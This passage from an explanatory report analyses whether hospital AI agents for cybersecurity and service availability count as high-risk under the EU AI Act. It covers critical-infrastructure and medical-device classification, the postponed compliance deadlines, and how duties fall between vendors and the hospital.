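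This duty probably doesn't reach most of the hospital's agents. A system can count as high-risk if it is a safety component of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lists digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not hospitals. The Act's preamble also says that components intended solely for cybersecurity "should not qualify as safety components" (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*). McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines draw the same distinction.

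The scope of the exclusion is unclear. The Commission's example is a program that watches an electricity grid's communications, alerts staff, and runs separately from the systems controlling the grid. An agent that can disconnect machines by itself differs from that example. The hospital's availability agent may not be "solely" for cybersecurity, since its job is to keep services running.

A system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a component whose malfunction would endanger health can qualify even if safety was never its purpose. A containment agent built into a laboratory analyser might meet that test. An agent defending the hospital's whole network would be harder to classify as a component of the analyser.

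None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already in use by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

If an agent did count as high-risk, the duties would fall unevenly on the vendor and the hospital. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to enable users to be aware of over-reliance. The hospital would normally be a deployer, an organisation that uses the system. But under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an organisation that develops an AI system and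 puts it into service under its own name is also a provider. A hospital that built its arbiter on a language model could therefore be both, though an arbiter that is a simple program for looking up written rules might not count as an AI system.

Under the same definitions, misuse is foreseeable if it may result from predictable interaction with other AI systems. So the vendor of a high-risk agent would find it hard to argue that it did not need to consider a clash with another company's agent. For agents outside the high-risk class, the hospital itself will have to negotiate the override, the safe stop and the duty to cooperate with other vendors' agents before it signs the contract.
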